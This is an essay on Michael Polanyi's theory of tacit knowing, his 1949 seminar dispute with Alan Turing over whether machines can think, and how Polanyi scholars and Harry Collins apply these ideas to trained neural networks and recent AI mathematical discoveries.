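# How Polanyi scholars read his dispute with Turing and apply it to artificial intelligence

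## Polanyi's theory of knowledge and the journal that studies it

Michael Polanyi (1891–1976) was a Hungarian-born doctor and physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In 1948 he gave up his chair of chemistry at Manchester for one in the social sciences. In a discussion there in 1949, he argued against Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, that a machine cannot represent a mind. Polanyi scholars, most of them his admirers, disagree about what he meant and whether his argument holds for computers that learn from examples.

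### Tacit knowing in an X-ray class

Polanyi's theory starts from his remark in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. He called this tacit knowing, which relies on clues that the knower cannot fully state. The stock example is cycling. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi pointed out that a person may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still cycle. Since a person can cycle while holding a false theory of balance, cycling can hardly consist in applying a theory.

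Mihály Héder's *Knowing your robot* (2026) retells Polanyi's account of a professor who taught medical students to read X-rays of the lungs. The professor tried to say explicitly what they should look for, but could only offer rather vague words. The students learned anyway, by looking while he pointed things out and named them. They then passed a test on images they had not seen, whose diagnoses the teachers had already confirmed. Because the test has right answers, a student who passes it knows something, although neither he nor his professor can write it down.

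A newcomer to the class looks at a chest X-ray and sees ribs, the shadow of the heart and some faint blotches in between. The professor looks at the same film and sees an old infection in the lung. His clues are patches of grey, the sharpness of an edge and the way one shadow lies across another. Polanyi says that the professor has *subsidiary awareness* of these clues, because he relies on them, and *focal awareness* of the whole, the diseased lung, because he attends to it by means of them. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi drew support from Gestalt psychology, the study of how people perceive wholes, which had found that parts look different inside a whole from the way they look alone, as a blotch on the film looks like scar tissue to the professor.

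Clues lose their meaning when a person focuses on them. In *Life's Irreducible Structure*, Polanyi (1968) gave the example of a person who repeats a word while listening closely to its sound, until the word means nothing. In the same way, a radiologist who stares at one patch simply as a patch of grey no longer sees the lung. But the word recovers its meaning as soon as the speaker thinks of a context for it, and Polanyi held that people deepen their understanding of complicated things by going back and forth between the details and the whole. He claimed only that a person cannot look *at* the clues and look *from* them to their meaning in the same act, and did not object to analysis itself.

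Polanyi also drew examples from medicine. In *Michael Polanyi and the Philosophy of Medicine*, Richard Gelwick recounts one about a psychiatrist who showed his students a rare kind of fit. The students argued over whether it was epileptic. The psychiatrist told them it was, but said he could not explain how to recognise one and they would have to learn from further experience. Gelwick thinks the whole theory is rooted in medical training, and notes that Polanyi took the terms "proximal", for the clues, and "distal", for the whole, from anatomy.

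Polanyi called what cannot be fully stated *unspecifiable*, a word he applied to the mind and denied applied to machines. It covers two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker is that the professor cannot list his clues, though he might with more patience or better words. The stronger is that even a complete list would not amount to the knowledge. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), his main philosophical book, Polanyi imagined a student who has studied a thousand thin cross-sections of the human body. He wrote that the sections fully determine where every organ lies, yet the student might not know how the organs are arranged.

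In Polanyi's view, using a diagram, or applying any word to a thing, is itself a skill, and more diagrams or words do not replace it. If the sections, with their order and spacing, fix the position of every organ, he would accept that the knowledge is on paper and that the student has trouble using it, but he would deny that this trouble is minor. The point matters for machines because programmers may find a way round a limit on what experts can list, but the problem is deeper if symbols are useless without a skill that is not itself made of symbols. The question is then whether a working computer has only symbols.

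### What physics leaves out of a machine

Polanyi also had a theory about the things people know, centred on machines. He liked to say that a full physical and chemical map of his watch would not reveal that it was a watch. The wheels and spring obey the laws of mechanics, but those laws leave open how the parts are shaped and arranged. The watchmaker's design restricts them so that the watch tells the time. Polanyi called such a restriction a boundary condition, a term he borrowed from physics. He used the term *dual control* to mean that physical laws govern the parts of the watch, while a separate principle, its design, governs how they work together.

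A broken watch shows the difference. Physics explains why the spring snapped, and the metal obeys the same laws broken as it did intact. Only someone who knows what the watch is for can call the break a failure.

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel challenged Polanyi at a panel in December 1967, which Holton, Polanyi and colleagues published as *Do Life Processes Transcend Physics and Chemistry?* Nagel said that every explanation in physics needs boundary conditions as well as laws, even when the events are purely physical. An astronomer who predicts a planet's path must put in its position and speed, which do not follow from the laws of motion either, yet nobody concludes from this that planets transcend physics. Nagel admitted that he did not fully understand why Polanyi thought the point was so important.

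Polanyi distinguished two kinds of boundary by where the observer's interest lies. A test tube bounds a chemical reaction, but the chemist is interested in the reaction, whereas in a machine the interest lies in the boundary itself. He thought mountains and planets belong with the test tube and so are not under dual control. But he conceded that a shift of attention can sometimes turn one kind of boundary into the other, which weakens the distinction because it then seems to depend partly on what the observer cares about. Dual control looks stronger as an account of what it takes to understand a machine than as a proof that the machine contains something beyond physics.

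Even if the argument succeeds completely, it groups machines with living things. Polanyi himself placed machines and organisms on one side of the break he found in nature, and lifeless matter on the other. A computer, which he would have called a *contrivance* (a made thing with a purpose), is in this respect as irreducible to physics as an organism. He needed a further claim to separate minds from computers, and in the 1968 article he made it quickly, writing that consciousness transcends mechanism as well as physics and calling this an "obvious fact". Much of the later argument over artificial intelligence concerns that claim.

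*Emergence* is the appearance of a higher level whose principles nobody can derive from the laws of the level below. Polanyi's clearest example is speech. Speakers make sounds, combine them into words from a vocabulary, and combine the words into sentences using a grammar. Above these levels are style and the content of the text. Each level leaves some things undetermined that the next level determines, so nobody can derive a vocabulary from phonetics or the content of a text from grammar. Polanyi allowed that a higher principle may have almost no effect at first and grow, so life could have emerged from chemistry without a definite first moment.

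The two halves of the theory, tacit knowing and emergence, have the same structure. The professor relies on grey patches to see a lung in an X-ray, much as the lung relies on the chemistry of its tissues to breathe. Gulick (2026), in *Emergence and Steps Toward Neo Polanyianism*, points out that Polanyi even identified emergence with tacit knowing, and complains that his readers have neglected this. Héder observes that emergence has drawn much more criticism than tacit knowing, although many philosophers accept some weaker form of emergence. A reader can therefore accept Polanyi's account of tacit knowing and still doubt his account of emergence.

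### Trust

The students in the X-ray class cannot at first see what their professor sees, and they have to believe that there is something on the film before they can find it. Polanyi generalised this into his *fiduciary programme* (from the Latin for trust), which holds that all knowing rests on confidence in powers and beliefs that the knower cannot prove. infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* connects this with the title *Personal Knowledge*, since Polanyi thought that every act of discovery involves strong feelings and commitments. Cannon (2021) quotes him as writing that liberalism was growing conscious of its "fiduciary foundations" and that the West had entered a "post-critical age", meaning one that no longer takes systematic doubt as its only guide.

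Héder grants that the programme cannot prove itself and replies that accepting it is one more act of trust. This is consistent, but a rival creed could give the same reply. The case for the programme therefore has to rest on the examples and on a check that Héder finds in Polanyi's treatment of evolution. Creatures whose trust in their own powers is badly misplaced tend not to survive, so this kind of trust, though fallible, is not simply a matter of taste.

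Teachers of medicine still draw practical lessons from Polanyi's theory. *Insights From Michael Polanyi*, a January 2026 editorial on medical education, argues that tacit knowledge passes from teacher to learner only through trust and long personal contact, and warns that machine learning may help displace bedside teaching.

### Hand-written rules and trained networks

In a rule-based program, a programmer states in advance what the computer should do in each kind of case, such as reporting a tumour if a shadow has a certain shape and density. A programmer building a neural network supplies a learning procedure instead. Training on many examples then sets the strengths of the connections among many simple units, and no one has to state a rule for recognising a tumour.

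Polanyi's professor could not have written the first program. But his students learned from examples and then took a test with confirmed answers, which is roughly how engineers train a network to read X-rays. In *The Rise of the Machine*, Lowney (2026) starts from the same development, noting that machines are learning skills, such as driving and speaking, that people once thought uniquely human.

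*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, a March 2026 paper on large language models (networks trained on text), offers an explanation of why such skills cannot be written down as rules. It rejects the view, which it attributes to the sociologist Harry Collins, that the physics of cycling is explicable in principle and that people simply cannot calculate fast enough to use it on the road. The paper argues that if-then rules are separate pieces, whereas a skill couples many continuously varying quantities, so no number of rules could capture it. This seems too strong. A trained network normally runs on a digital computer, as a very long series of exact steps on numbers of limited precision, and it handles continuous quantities well enough, so separate steps cannot in themselves be the obstacle. It is more likely that nobody can say which rules to write,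 which returns us to the weaker of Polanyi's two claims about the unspecifiable.

### *Tradition and Discovery*

Much of the discussion of these ideas has taken place in one small journal, *Tradition and Discovery*, which the Polanyi Society owns and publishes. Admirers of Polanyi formed the society in the early 1970s as the Society of Explorers and renamed it later. A 2019 notice, the British Personalist Forum's *Tradition and Discovery*, describes three issues a year, free to read online, and an erratic schedule in the early period. Phil Mullins, who has also written on Polanyi and computing, edited the journal for more than twenty years. According to the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2025), authors pay no fee, and the editor screens unsolicited articles and sends those that pass to two readers for blind review. Only the editor reviews invited pieces, which include book reviews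 and interviews. Since 2025 the journal has published articles in batches and then collected them into a volume.

The author index, the Polanyi Society's *Article Authors*, reaches back to the spring of 1974 and lists several hundred articles. Four have computing or artificial intelligence in their titles:

| Volume year | Author | Subject named in the title |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–85 | Joan Crewdson | the "cybernetic dream" (cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in machines and animals) |
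| 2011–12 | Charles Lowney | knowledge in the age of "intelligent" machines |
| 2014–15 | Jean Bocharova | connectionism, the study of mind through neural networks |
| 2026 | Mihály Héder | robots and AI |

A generous count might also include R. P. Doede on transhumanism (2008–09), David Agler on machines (2012–13), and Héder and Daniel Paksi on non-human knowledge (2018). Still, twenty-seven years separate Crewdson's article from Lowney's, and ChatGPT arrived during the eleven years before Héder's. Titles are a crude measure, since an article on emergence may discuss computers at length. The index may also miss some early pieces, and it leaves out book reviews. One such review, in the third issue of 2026, is of Jeffrey Kane's *The Emergence of Mind*, which the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2026) describes as a book on the meeting, or non-meeting, of mind and technology.

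The same people have published much of their relevant work, including some of the main texts, outside *Tradition and Discovery*. The reading list for the Society's online discussion of AI in March 2026 included Mullins's essay on Polanyi and contemporary AI from the journal *Polanyiana* (2022) and Lowney's chapter on neural networks from a 2021 Bloomsbury anthology (Polanyi Society, *Zoom Session Recordings and Transcript*, 2026). Héder and Paksi argued about robots and tacit knowledge in *Appraisal*, a British philosophy journal, in 2012.

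Most contributors are sympathetic to Polanyi, and some admire him. Gelwick calls him a "physician of culture" and writes of the challenge Polanyi poses to his "followers". Héder dedicates his article on robots to his friend Mullins, in a 2026 volume that opens by honouring the careers of Mullins and another long-time Polanyi scholar, Murray Jardine. The contributors do disagree with one another. The journal gave much of one issue in 2012–13 to Tihamér Margitay's criticisms of Polanyi's account of levels and replies from several of Polanyi's defenders. But few contributors doubt that tacit knowing exists, and their agreement is weak evidence for it, since people who doubted it would have little reason to join them. Their disagreement about machines is more informative, because they accept most of the same premises.

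## The 1949 exchange with Turing and what scholars make of it

Dorothy Emmet, Manchester's professor of philosophy, held a seminar on the mind and the computing machine on 27 October 1949. Participants included Polanyi, Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the physiologist J. Z. Young. Polanyi had written out his case by 13 September and sent it to Newman and Turing in advance. Blum (2010) first published this statement in *Michael Polanyi*, along with minutes by an unidentified member of the philosophy department. The minutes are only five typed pages, headed "rough draft", so scholars have had to base their readings on a few terse lines.

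### Polanyi's argument

Polanyi began by assuming that a computer can do exactly what a *formal system* can do. A formal system is a set of symbols, axioms and exact rules for deriving statements from them. He knew that real machines break down and that real rules can be ambiguous, but he set both problems aside by imagining a faultless machine and perfectly clear rules. The rest of the statement depends on this assumption, which Héder rejects because he thinks it confuses computers with formal systems.

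Polanyi then turned to the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown around 1930 that any consistent formal system containing ordinary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. A mathematician who follows Gödel's proof can see that one of these statements is true and adopt it as a new axiom. The enlarged system has an undecided statement of its own, so the mathematician can repeat the process without end. Polanyi thought only a mind could carry out this procedure, and called the argument conclusive.

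He found the same pattern in the work of another logician, Alfred Tarski, who showed that a consistent formal language cannot include a word "true" that applies to its own sentences. If it did, it would contain a version of "this sentence is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. Polanyi wrote that people can always step back and ask whether what they have just said is true. He called this reflection, and concluded that the mind's powers are wider than those of any formal language.

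Polanyi then turned from logic to law. Reformers in France and Switzerland had tried to make judges apply the legal codes strictly, but a body of interpretation still grew up around the codes, since no rule can settle how it applies to every case. Polanyi took the general reason from Kant. A rule for applying rules would itself need applying, so at some point a person has to use judgment, which Kant said must be practised and cannot be taught. Polanyi inferred that judgment cannot be built into a machine because it cannot be taught. This is the weakest inference in the statement, because if people acquire judgment by practice, he needed to show that a machine could not practise too, and he did not try.

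Polanyi thought that science also depends on judgment, because scientists have no formal test for deciding which conclusions from experience to accept. He concluded that anyone who relies on induction, or reasoning from observed cases to general conclusions, is trusting a power that machines lack. He ended by denying mechanical determinism, arguing that a brain that works as a machine does not determine the mind, and that a brain that does determine the mind must obey laws nobody has yet conceived.

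### Notes in the margin

Somebody wrote objections on the copy that survives among Polanyi's papers. The annotator objected to the claim that no one can formalise the endless search for new axioms, writing that this is impossible only in the same language, and that "we can formalize the meta-language", the language used to talk about the first. Beside the claim that human minds are not subject to the limits Tarski found, the annotator wrote, "But they are. Otherwise we get into the paradoxes." The annotator also corrected Polanyi's "arithmetic and advanced geometry" to number theory.

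The note about paradoxes is a good objection. A person who insists that every sentence, including his own, is either true or false can contradict himself by saying "what I am now saying is false." He can avoid this by using a higher level of language to talk about a lower one, but a programmer could program a machine to do the same.

Blum compared the handwriting with Turing's manuscripts and thinks the notes could be Turing's. Gonçalves (2020) adds in *Machines will think* that the notes fit what Turing said at the seminar and elsewhere. But Newman had read the statement too, and most logicians would have made these objections, so their content is weak evidence of who wrote them.

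### A system F and its sentence G

Newman opened the discussion by attacking the argument from Gödel. He said the statements that lie outside a system come from a definite rule, so a machine can produce them.

An example shows what he meant. Let F be a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to use the axioms and rules of F to construct a sentence G that is true exactly if F contains no proof of G. If F proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof takes only simple calculation. But G amounts to a denial that such a proof exists, so F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

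G can be constructed mechanically, so a program can start with F, construct G, add it as an axiom to make a new system F₁, construct the corresponding sentence G₁, and so on. Polanyi had wrongly said that no computing machine could do this, but he later granted the point in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). Gonçalves quotes the passage in which Polanyi credits Turing with showing that a machine can assert an indefinite sequence of such sentences.

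A defender of Polanyi can make a better argument. The program that keeps adding axioms is itself a fixed set of rules, so everything it will ever assert belongs to one larger system, and that system has a Gödel sentence that the program never asserts. The philosopher J. R. Lucas gave this argument its classic form in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). He wrote that for any consistent machine capable of simple arithmetic, there is a formula that the machine cannot produce as true but that we can see to be true.

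But the mathematician has proved only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. He gets beyond F only if he knows that F is consistent, and it is hard to see how he could know this about a system rich enough to match everything a human mathematician can do. Feeling sure is not enough, since Gottlob Frege felt sure of the axioms of his logic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

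Mathematicians make mistakes, and Turing expected machines to make them too. In a radio talk of about 1951, which Gonçalves quotes, he said that machines would sometimes err and sometimes make "new and very interesting statements". Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a fallible machine from correctly asserting G. Lucas's argument compares a machine that never contradicts itself with a person who somehow knows that it never does, and neither is much like a working mathematician.

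Polanyi had another argument, which would apply even if arithmetic were complete, so the failure of his Gödel argument does not affect it. He answered Newman's objection by saying that the "semantic function" lies outside the formal system. He explained this in a 1954 lecture, *Rules of Rightness*. Somebody has to recognise marks on paper as symbols, take the axioms to assert something, and find the proof convincing, and none of these acts belongs to the system. He compared a fully formalised system to a gate that a clown sets up in an empty arena, carefully unlocks, and locks again behind him, though he could have walked round it. *Notes on Polanyi's 1954 Lecture "Rules of Rightness"* (Mullins, 2023) traces this idea from the 1949 statement through a 1951 article.

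### "Not yet" specified

Late in the seminar, Polanyi said that a machine is fully specifiable and a mind is not. According to the minutes, which Jack Copeland edited as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that it would be impossible to find the program in even a fairly simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain.

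Turing gave an example of such a machine in his 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He had set up the Manchester computer with a small program that took in a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the next one. The computer had a program, so an observer who failed to find it could not conclude that there was none. By the same reasoning, an observer who cannot say what rules a doctor follows when reading an X-ray has not shown that the doctor's brain follows no rules.

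This is a strong answer to the weaker of Polanyi's two claims, that people cannot list what they know. Polanyi's reply in the minutes relies on the stronger one. He said that logical problems cannot be solved by empirical methods, and that the terms people use to specify the mind's operations do not specify the mind. In terms of the earlier example of the student with a thousand cross-sections of the body, Turing expects that someone will one day complete the set, and Polanyi answers that even a complete set needs someone who can read it. Polanyi may be right, but at the seminar he offered no reason why a machine could not do the reading.

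Wolfe Mays heard the exchange as a young lecturer in Emmet's department, and soon afterwards wrote *Can Machines Think?*, one of the early replies to Turing's 1950 paper. In a recollection in the journal *Appraisal* in 2000, which Blum quotes, he said that Turing was obviously identifying the mind with the brain, whereas Polanyi called only the mind unspecifiable. Turing does pass from one to the other in a single sentence. But Polanyi had invited this by drawing a conclusion about the brain from premises about the mind in the last step of his own statement. The two also disagreed about whether a full account of the brain would be an account of the mind, and Mays's distinction assumes that Polanyi was right about this.

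### Did they agree about rules?

Blum thinks Turing and Polanyi had more in common than this suggests. He points to a remark in which Turing describes a machine that takes problems as its objectives and deals with them by rules distinct from those objectives. The note-taker then refers to Polanyi's distinction between mechanically following rules one knows nothing about and following rules one knows about. Blum says Turing explicitly sides with Polanyi on this distinction.

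The next lines of the minutes weaken Blum's reading. In them, Polanyi seems to respond that he himself "tries to identify" the rules of a logical system with the rules that determine our behaviour, "and these are quite different things". Blum proposes that the note-taker left out a name, and that Polanyi was accusing *Turing* of identifying them. The correction is sensible, because otherwise Polanyi contradicts himself in mid-sentence. But it means Polanyi was protesting at the point where Blum finds agreement.

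Emmet then said that the vital difference seemed to be that a machine is not conscious. Turing answered with an addition sum on a blackboard, where a person can consciously choose and follow a method while the neural mechanism works unconsciously. He said one should keep these two sets of rules apart, and offered this as an example of how a *machine* may act. Polanyi took him to be suggesting that someone could eventually specify the semantic function, and denied it. Both men distinguished following a rule from knowing it, but Polanyi thought the distinction separated people from machines and Turing thought it could apply within a machine. Blum (2009), in *The Immortality of the Intellect Revived*, had come closer to this reading when he wrote that they disagreed over whether anyone could program a machine to operate responsibly.

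Blum also draws evidence from Turing's 1939 paper on systems of logic, which he says Polanyi found more important than the famous 1950 paper. In it Turing described mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition and ingenuity. He wrote that before Gödel, some people had hoped to replace all intuitive judgments with a finite number of rules. In a footnote, he said he was leaving out the most important faculty, the one that picks out topics of interest.

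But there is little evidence that Polanyi ranked the papers this way. In *Personal Knowledge*, he cites the 1939 paper as foreshadowing what Turing told the seminar. The passage in Gonçalves shows that he attaches this citation to his concession that a machine can go on adding Gödel sentences. Blum supposes that the pages on intuition drew Polanyi's attention, and perhaps they did, but in this passage he uses the paper to state a result that counted against his own position.

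### From the seminar to the imitation game

Turing published his paper proposing a test of machine intelligence a year later. In the best-known version of his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Hodges, in *Discussion on the Mind and the Computing Machine, 27 October 1949*, regards the seminar as one stimulus for the paper. Gonçalves goes further and reads the paper as part of a controversy with Polanyi, Jefferson and the physicist Douglas Hartree. In a lecture in June 1949, Jefferson had demanded that a machine write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and Gonçalves thinks Turing got the idea of using conversation as the standard for thinking from that lecture.

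Gonçalves links Polanyi to one of the objections that Turing answered in 1950, the "argument from informality of behaviour". It holds that no set of rules can tell a person what to do in every circumstance, so people cannot be machines. This is close to Polanyi's example of the judges. Turing replied by distinguishing rules of conduct, which a person can be conscious of, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, which govern his body whether he knows them or not. He argued that an absence of rules of conduct does not show an absence of laws of behaviour. Gonçalves's reading of this part of the paper is convincing because Turing's reply addresses what he and Polanyi had argued about at the seminar.

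He also infers that chess was still Turing's preferred test of machine intelligence when the seminar opened, partly because Polanyi mentions chess in *Personal Knowledge* just after describing Turing's contribution. This inference is less well supported, because Polanyi does not attribute the example to Turing and the minutes contain nothing about chess.

Jonathan Swinton, a biographer of Turing, is less impressed by the seminar. He writes in *Manchester minds and MIT ones* that it "didn't make that much progress", though he thinks one participant's obtuseness may have provoked Turing into writing the 1950 paper. The participants did spend much of the evening session on brain traces, a frog and the memory of the octopus. Swinton also found a note about a further evening's discussion with Turing, Polanyi, Newman, Jefferson and Young. Its writer, J. Yule Bogue, who ran a chemical company's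 drugs division, joked that a computer might have sorted the arguments out a bit. The minutes of the seminar don't record anyone changing his mind. Yet the meeting was more productive than Swinton suggests, because Polanyi later gave up the claim that a machine could not add Gödel sentences, and Turing answered an objection much like Polanyi's in print.

Polanyi dismissed Turing's imitation game. In a footnote to *Personal Knowledge*, which Blum quotes, he says that Turing had turned the question of whether machines can think into the experimental question of whether a computer could deceive us about its own nature as successfully as a human could. Blum finds the dismissal surprising and supposes that the playfulness of Turing's paper alarmed Polanyi.

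This describes the rules fairly, since the machine wins by passing for a person, but it leaves out why winning might be evidence of anything. The interrogator may ask for a sonnet and then ask why one word in it is better than another, and the machine has to answer as a person would. Turing also objected to trickery. In the radio talk of about 1951, he said that arranging a machine's experiences to produce a structure planned in advance would be cheating, almost on a par with hiding a man inside. Still, Polanyi had a reason to distrust any such test. If the difference between a mind and a machine lies in who understands the symbols, that difference could remain even when the machine produces all the right symbols.

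### Newman's question in 2026

Newman had proposed a harder experiment than conversation. He told Polanyi that logic could not settle the matter, which depended on the belief that a machine cannot do anything radically new. The interesting question, he said, was whether a machine could produce Gödel's original paper. Blum thinks Newman conceded that machines can do nothing new, but Newman's next words make it more likely that he was proposing to find out whether they can.

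A result of October 2026 comes close to the test he had in mind. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether a list of conditions can all hold together, where each condition has a form such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, which is more than a billion billion for sixty variables. Cook explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) that the hypothesis held that the worst-case time grows exponentially with n. The AI company Anthropic refuted it in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. One of its Claude models found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

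This refutes the view that only minds discover new mathematics. It does so even if one grants Polanyi's opening assumption that a computer is just a formal system in operation, because such a system found the algorithm. The discovery also did not require the kind of step beyond the axioms that Polanyi took from Gödel. The proof, as checked in Lean, follows from axioms people already had, as do most human discoveries in mathematics. Even if minds can see the truth of some sentences that machines cannot prove, most original mathematics does not depend on that ability.

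Newman might still have said that Gödel chose his own question. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in which an employee who was not a mathematician asked a Claude model to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematics to the model. Its first 650 ideas failed. He told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about sixty copies of itself and found a new lower bound, though not a proof of the hypothesis. The employee supplied the problem, which generations of mathematicians had already made famous, so this case does not test the faculty that Turing left out in 1939, the ability to tell which topics are interesting.

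This leaves open whether the model understands what it proves. Polanyi argued in 1954 that moving symbols by rule is no proof until it convinces somebody. Lean can check the steps, but someone still has to see that the definitions in the file describe 3-SAT and not some easier problem. On the site where Anthropic posted the paper, the extent of human understanding is labeled "some parts". For the other parts, people are doing what Polanyi called shifting their confidence to a machine. He could reply that they understand the theorem and have reason to trust the checker, and that a proof requires no more understanding than this. But people would then be accepting steps that none of them had followed, and their having to accept the result would tell us little about the model that found it. A teacher has to approve a student's proof too, and we don't conclude from this that the student didn't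 understand it.

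## Readings that keep a line between persons and machines

Phil Mullins reads Polanyi as drawing a firm line between minds and machines, because symbols mean nothing until a person supplies something. According to the Polanyi Society (2026), Mullins's essay "Michael Polanyi and Contemporary AI" (2022) covers Polanyi's early remarks on computers and his exchange with Turing, as well as neural networks and predictive analytics, and ends by applying Polanyi's ideas to digital culture. Mullins explains the basis for the line in his 2023 notes on the "Rules of Rightness" lecture.

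### What people add to a contrivance

In 1951 Polanyi published "The Hypothesis of Cybernetics", a three-page contribution to a debate among philosophers. Writers on cybernetics thought that feedback could explain purpose. An anti-aircraft gun with radar, for example, keeps correcting its aim as the plane moves, and so seems to pursue it. Mullins points out that Polanyi reused his notes for the 1949 seminar in his reply. Polanyi again treated computers as formal systems, and said it was "logically fallacious" to speak of completely eliminating the unformalised elements of such a system. He called the user's contributions "unformalised supplements".

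A shopkeeper who adds up a bill on a calculator supplies several of these supplements. She reads the marks on the display as numbers, takes the numbers to be prices, and judges that adding them is the right thing to do. If the total is absurd, she notices and starts again. An engineer could build some of this into a better till, with a scanner for the prices and a check for absurd totals. But someone would then have to understand that till, so in Polanyi's view engineers can move the supplements but never get rid of them.

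The user also supplies a purpose. In one of his Gifford Lectures, Polanyi said that a person can identify a machine only by believing that it works, and so that it serves some purpose he shares or thinks reasonable for somebody else. Mullins finds the same view in the 1954 lecture. There, Polanyi describes the mind as the agent directing whatever remains unformalised, and he concludes that no artefact can represent the mind.

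Polanyi thought machines and organisms were very alike in structure, yet he still called a computer a contrivance. The Polanyi Society's *Tempering the AI Revolution* (2026), a list of discussion questions, connects these views. It says that contrivances have dual control, as persons do, but function only through persons who dwell in them. To dwell in a tool, in Polanyi's sense, is to rely on it as if it were part of one's body, as a blind man feels the pavement through his stick. The questions leave open whether deep neural networks are a new type of contrivance and whether Polanyi foresaw predictive analytics, the use of patterns in past data to estimate what is likely to happen.

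A network that reads X-rays fits this account fairly well. Doctors confirmed the diagnoses in its training data, and a doctor has to decide what to do about a score of 0.8. A driverless car fits it less well, because its output goes to the steering and brakes while the passenger may be asleep. The car depends on people for its purpose, such as getting someone to the airport, but nobody has to interpret its output during the trip. Polanyi might answer that the engineers did the interpreting beforehand. That would be true of a car running on hand-written rules, but engineers who train a network don't decide what the car should make of each scene.

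Robert Doede applied Polanyi to transhumanism, the hope that people will use technology to turn themselves into a species without biological bodies. Transhumanists can find some encouragement in Polanyi, since he thought that technology helped raise human beings above the other animals. But in "Technologies and Species Transitions" (2011), whose abstract the Polanyi Society reprinted in its journal, Doede concludes that transhumanism completes the ideals of knowledge that Polanyi spent most of his career denouncing. He presumably means the ideal of wholly explicit knowledge, which anyone could copy from a brain to a computer without loss. If knowing depends on clues that a person feels in and through a body, a copy of what he can state would leave out most of what he knows. This is a good objection to copying a person's statements, but a weaker one to copying the workings of his brain, which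 would include whatever the brain does with clues he can't describe.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins draws the line inside the person, putting the human body on the same side as machines and only what people get from society on the other. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* (2011), a reply to two reviewers of his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins recalls that he had never heard of Polanyi when he first wrote about how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. A referee told him that his subject was tacit knowledge. He adopted the term but not Polanyi's interest in personal insight, and he treats knowledge as "stuff" that passes between people.

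Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is tacit for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what a learner needs to hear. A laser builder who always keeps one wire short, and has never thought to mention it, has knowledge of this kind, and the right question would bring it out.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as the ability to ride a bicycle.
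- *Collective* tacit knowledge comes only from living in a society. An example is knowing when it is appropriate to laugh at a joke.

Collins thinks that collective knowledge belongs to the society and that its members only draw on it. According to Taber's *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (2013), Collins compares the brains in a society to the neurons in one brain and regards individuals as parasites.

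In contrast, he thinks people could in principle make somatic knowledge explicit. Human bodies happen to react too slowly for cyclists to balance by following a rule. On the Moon, he notes, a bicycle would topple more slowly, so a rider might have time to apply one. A fast enough machine could apply one on Earth.

His argument about machines relies on what he calls strings. A string is anything with an order that someone could interpret, such as letters on a page, sound waves or the parts of a machine. People can make knowledge explicit by putting it into words, or by building a machine that does the job by cause and effect, without understanding anything. Lowney, who reviewed the book in *Tradition and Discovery*, compares the machine method with proof in a formal system, which leaves nothing to insight. A robot that stays upright on a bicycle is a kind of proof that its mechanism is enough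 for balance.

Suppose an engineer gives a bicycle-riding robot a tilt sensor, a motor on the handlebars and a rule to steer towards the side the bicycle is falling to, and to steer harder the faster it falls. If the robot stays up, she has written down a way of balancing that anyone can read. If she instead trains a neural network to steer, and that robot stays up too, all she has is a long list of connection strengths. The list is fully explicit in one sense, because she can copy it into another robot, but she may learn nothing from it about how to balance.

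Collins's book treats trained networks as mechanical, much like animals that learn by reward. This is fair to the extent that the second robot shows balancing needs only a mechanism, but the robot doesn't show that people can state how balancing is done. In his reply, Collins adds that building a machine makes knowledge explicit because nobody would build one without being able to use or interpret it, a condition he says he had neglected to mention. But the engineer with the network can use her robot without being able to interpret it, and Collins's phrase "use or interpret" doesn't distinguish between the two.

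In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013), Tim Thornton makes a related objection, that Collins blurs the distinction between knowledge and the things it can be about. A physicist may have a complete theory of cycling and still be unable to ride a bicycle. She has made explicit her own knowledge of balance, which differs from the cyclist's.

### Lowney's objection and Collins's reply

Lowney thinks Collins makes bodily skill look mechanical partly through his choice of examples. Collins compares skilled people with a sieve that sorts stones by size, which has no intentions, and with a typist who copies a text and aims only to reproduce it. Lowney suggests looking instead at a fighter who meets an unfamiliar strike with a new and fitting movement, or at a jazz musician improvising the next chord, where it is hard to separate the body's contribution from the culture's.

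Lowney also argues that Collins misunderstands what makes knowledge tacit. Collins calls knowledge tacit when people cannot, or at least do not, state it, but Polanyi, as Lowney reads him, thinks it depends on how a person uses the knowledge. A pianist may be able to describe her fingering in detail, but it is tacit during a concert, when she relies on it while attending to the music. So even a full written account of a skill would not eliminate tacit knowing. Lowney adds that symbols are not knowledge until someone interprets them, as Collins himself insists, so a mechanism on its own should not count as explicit knowledge either.

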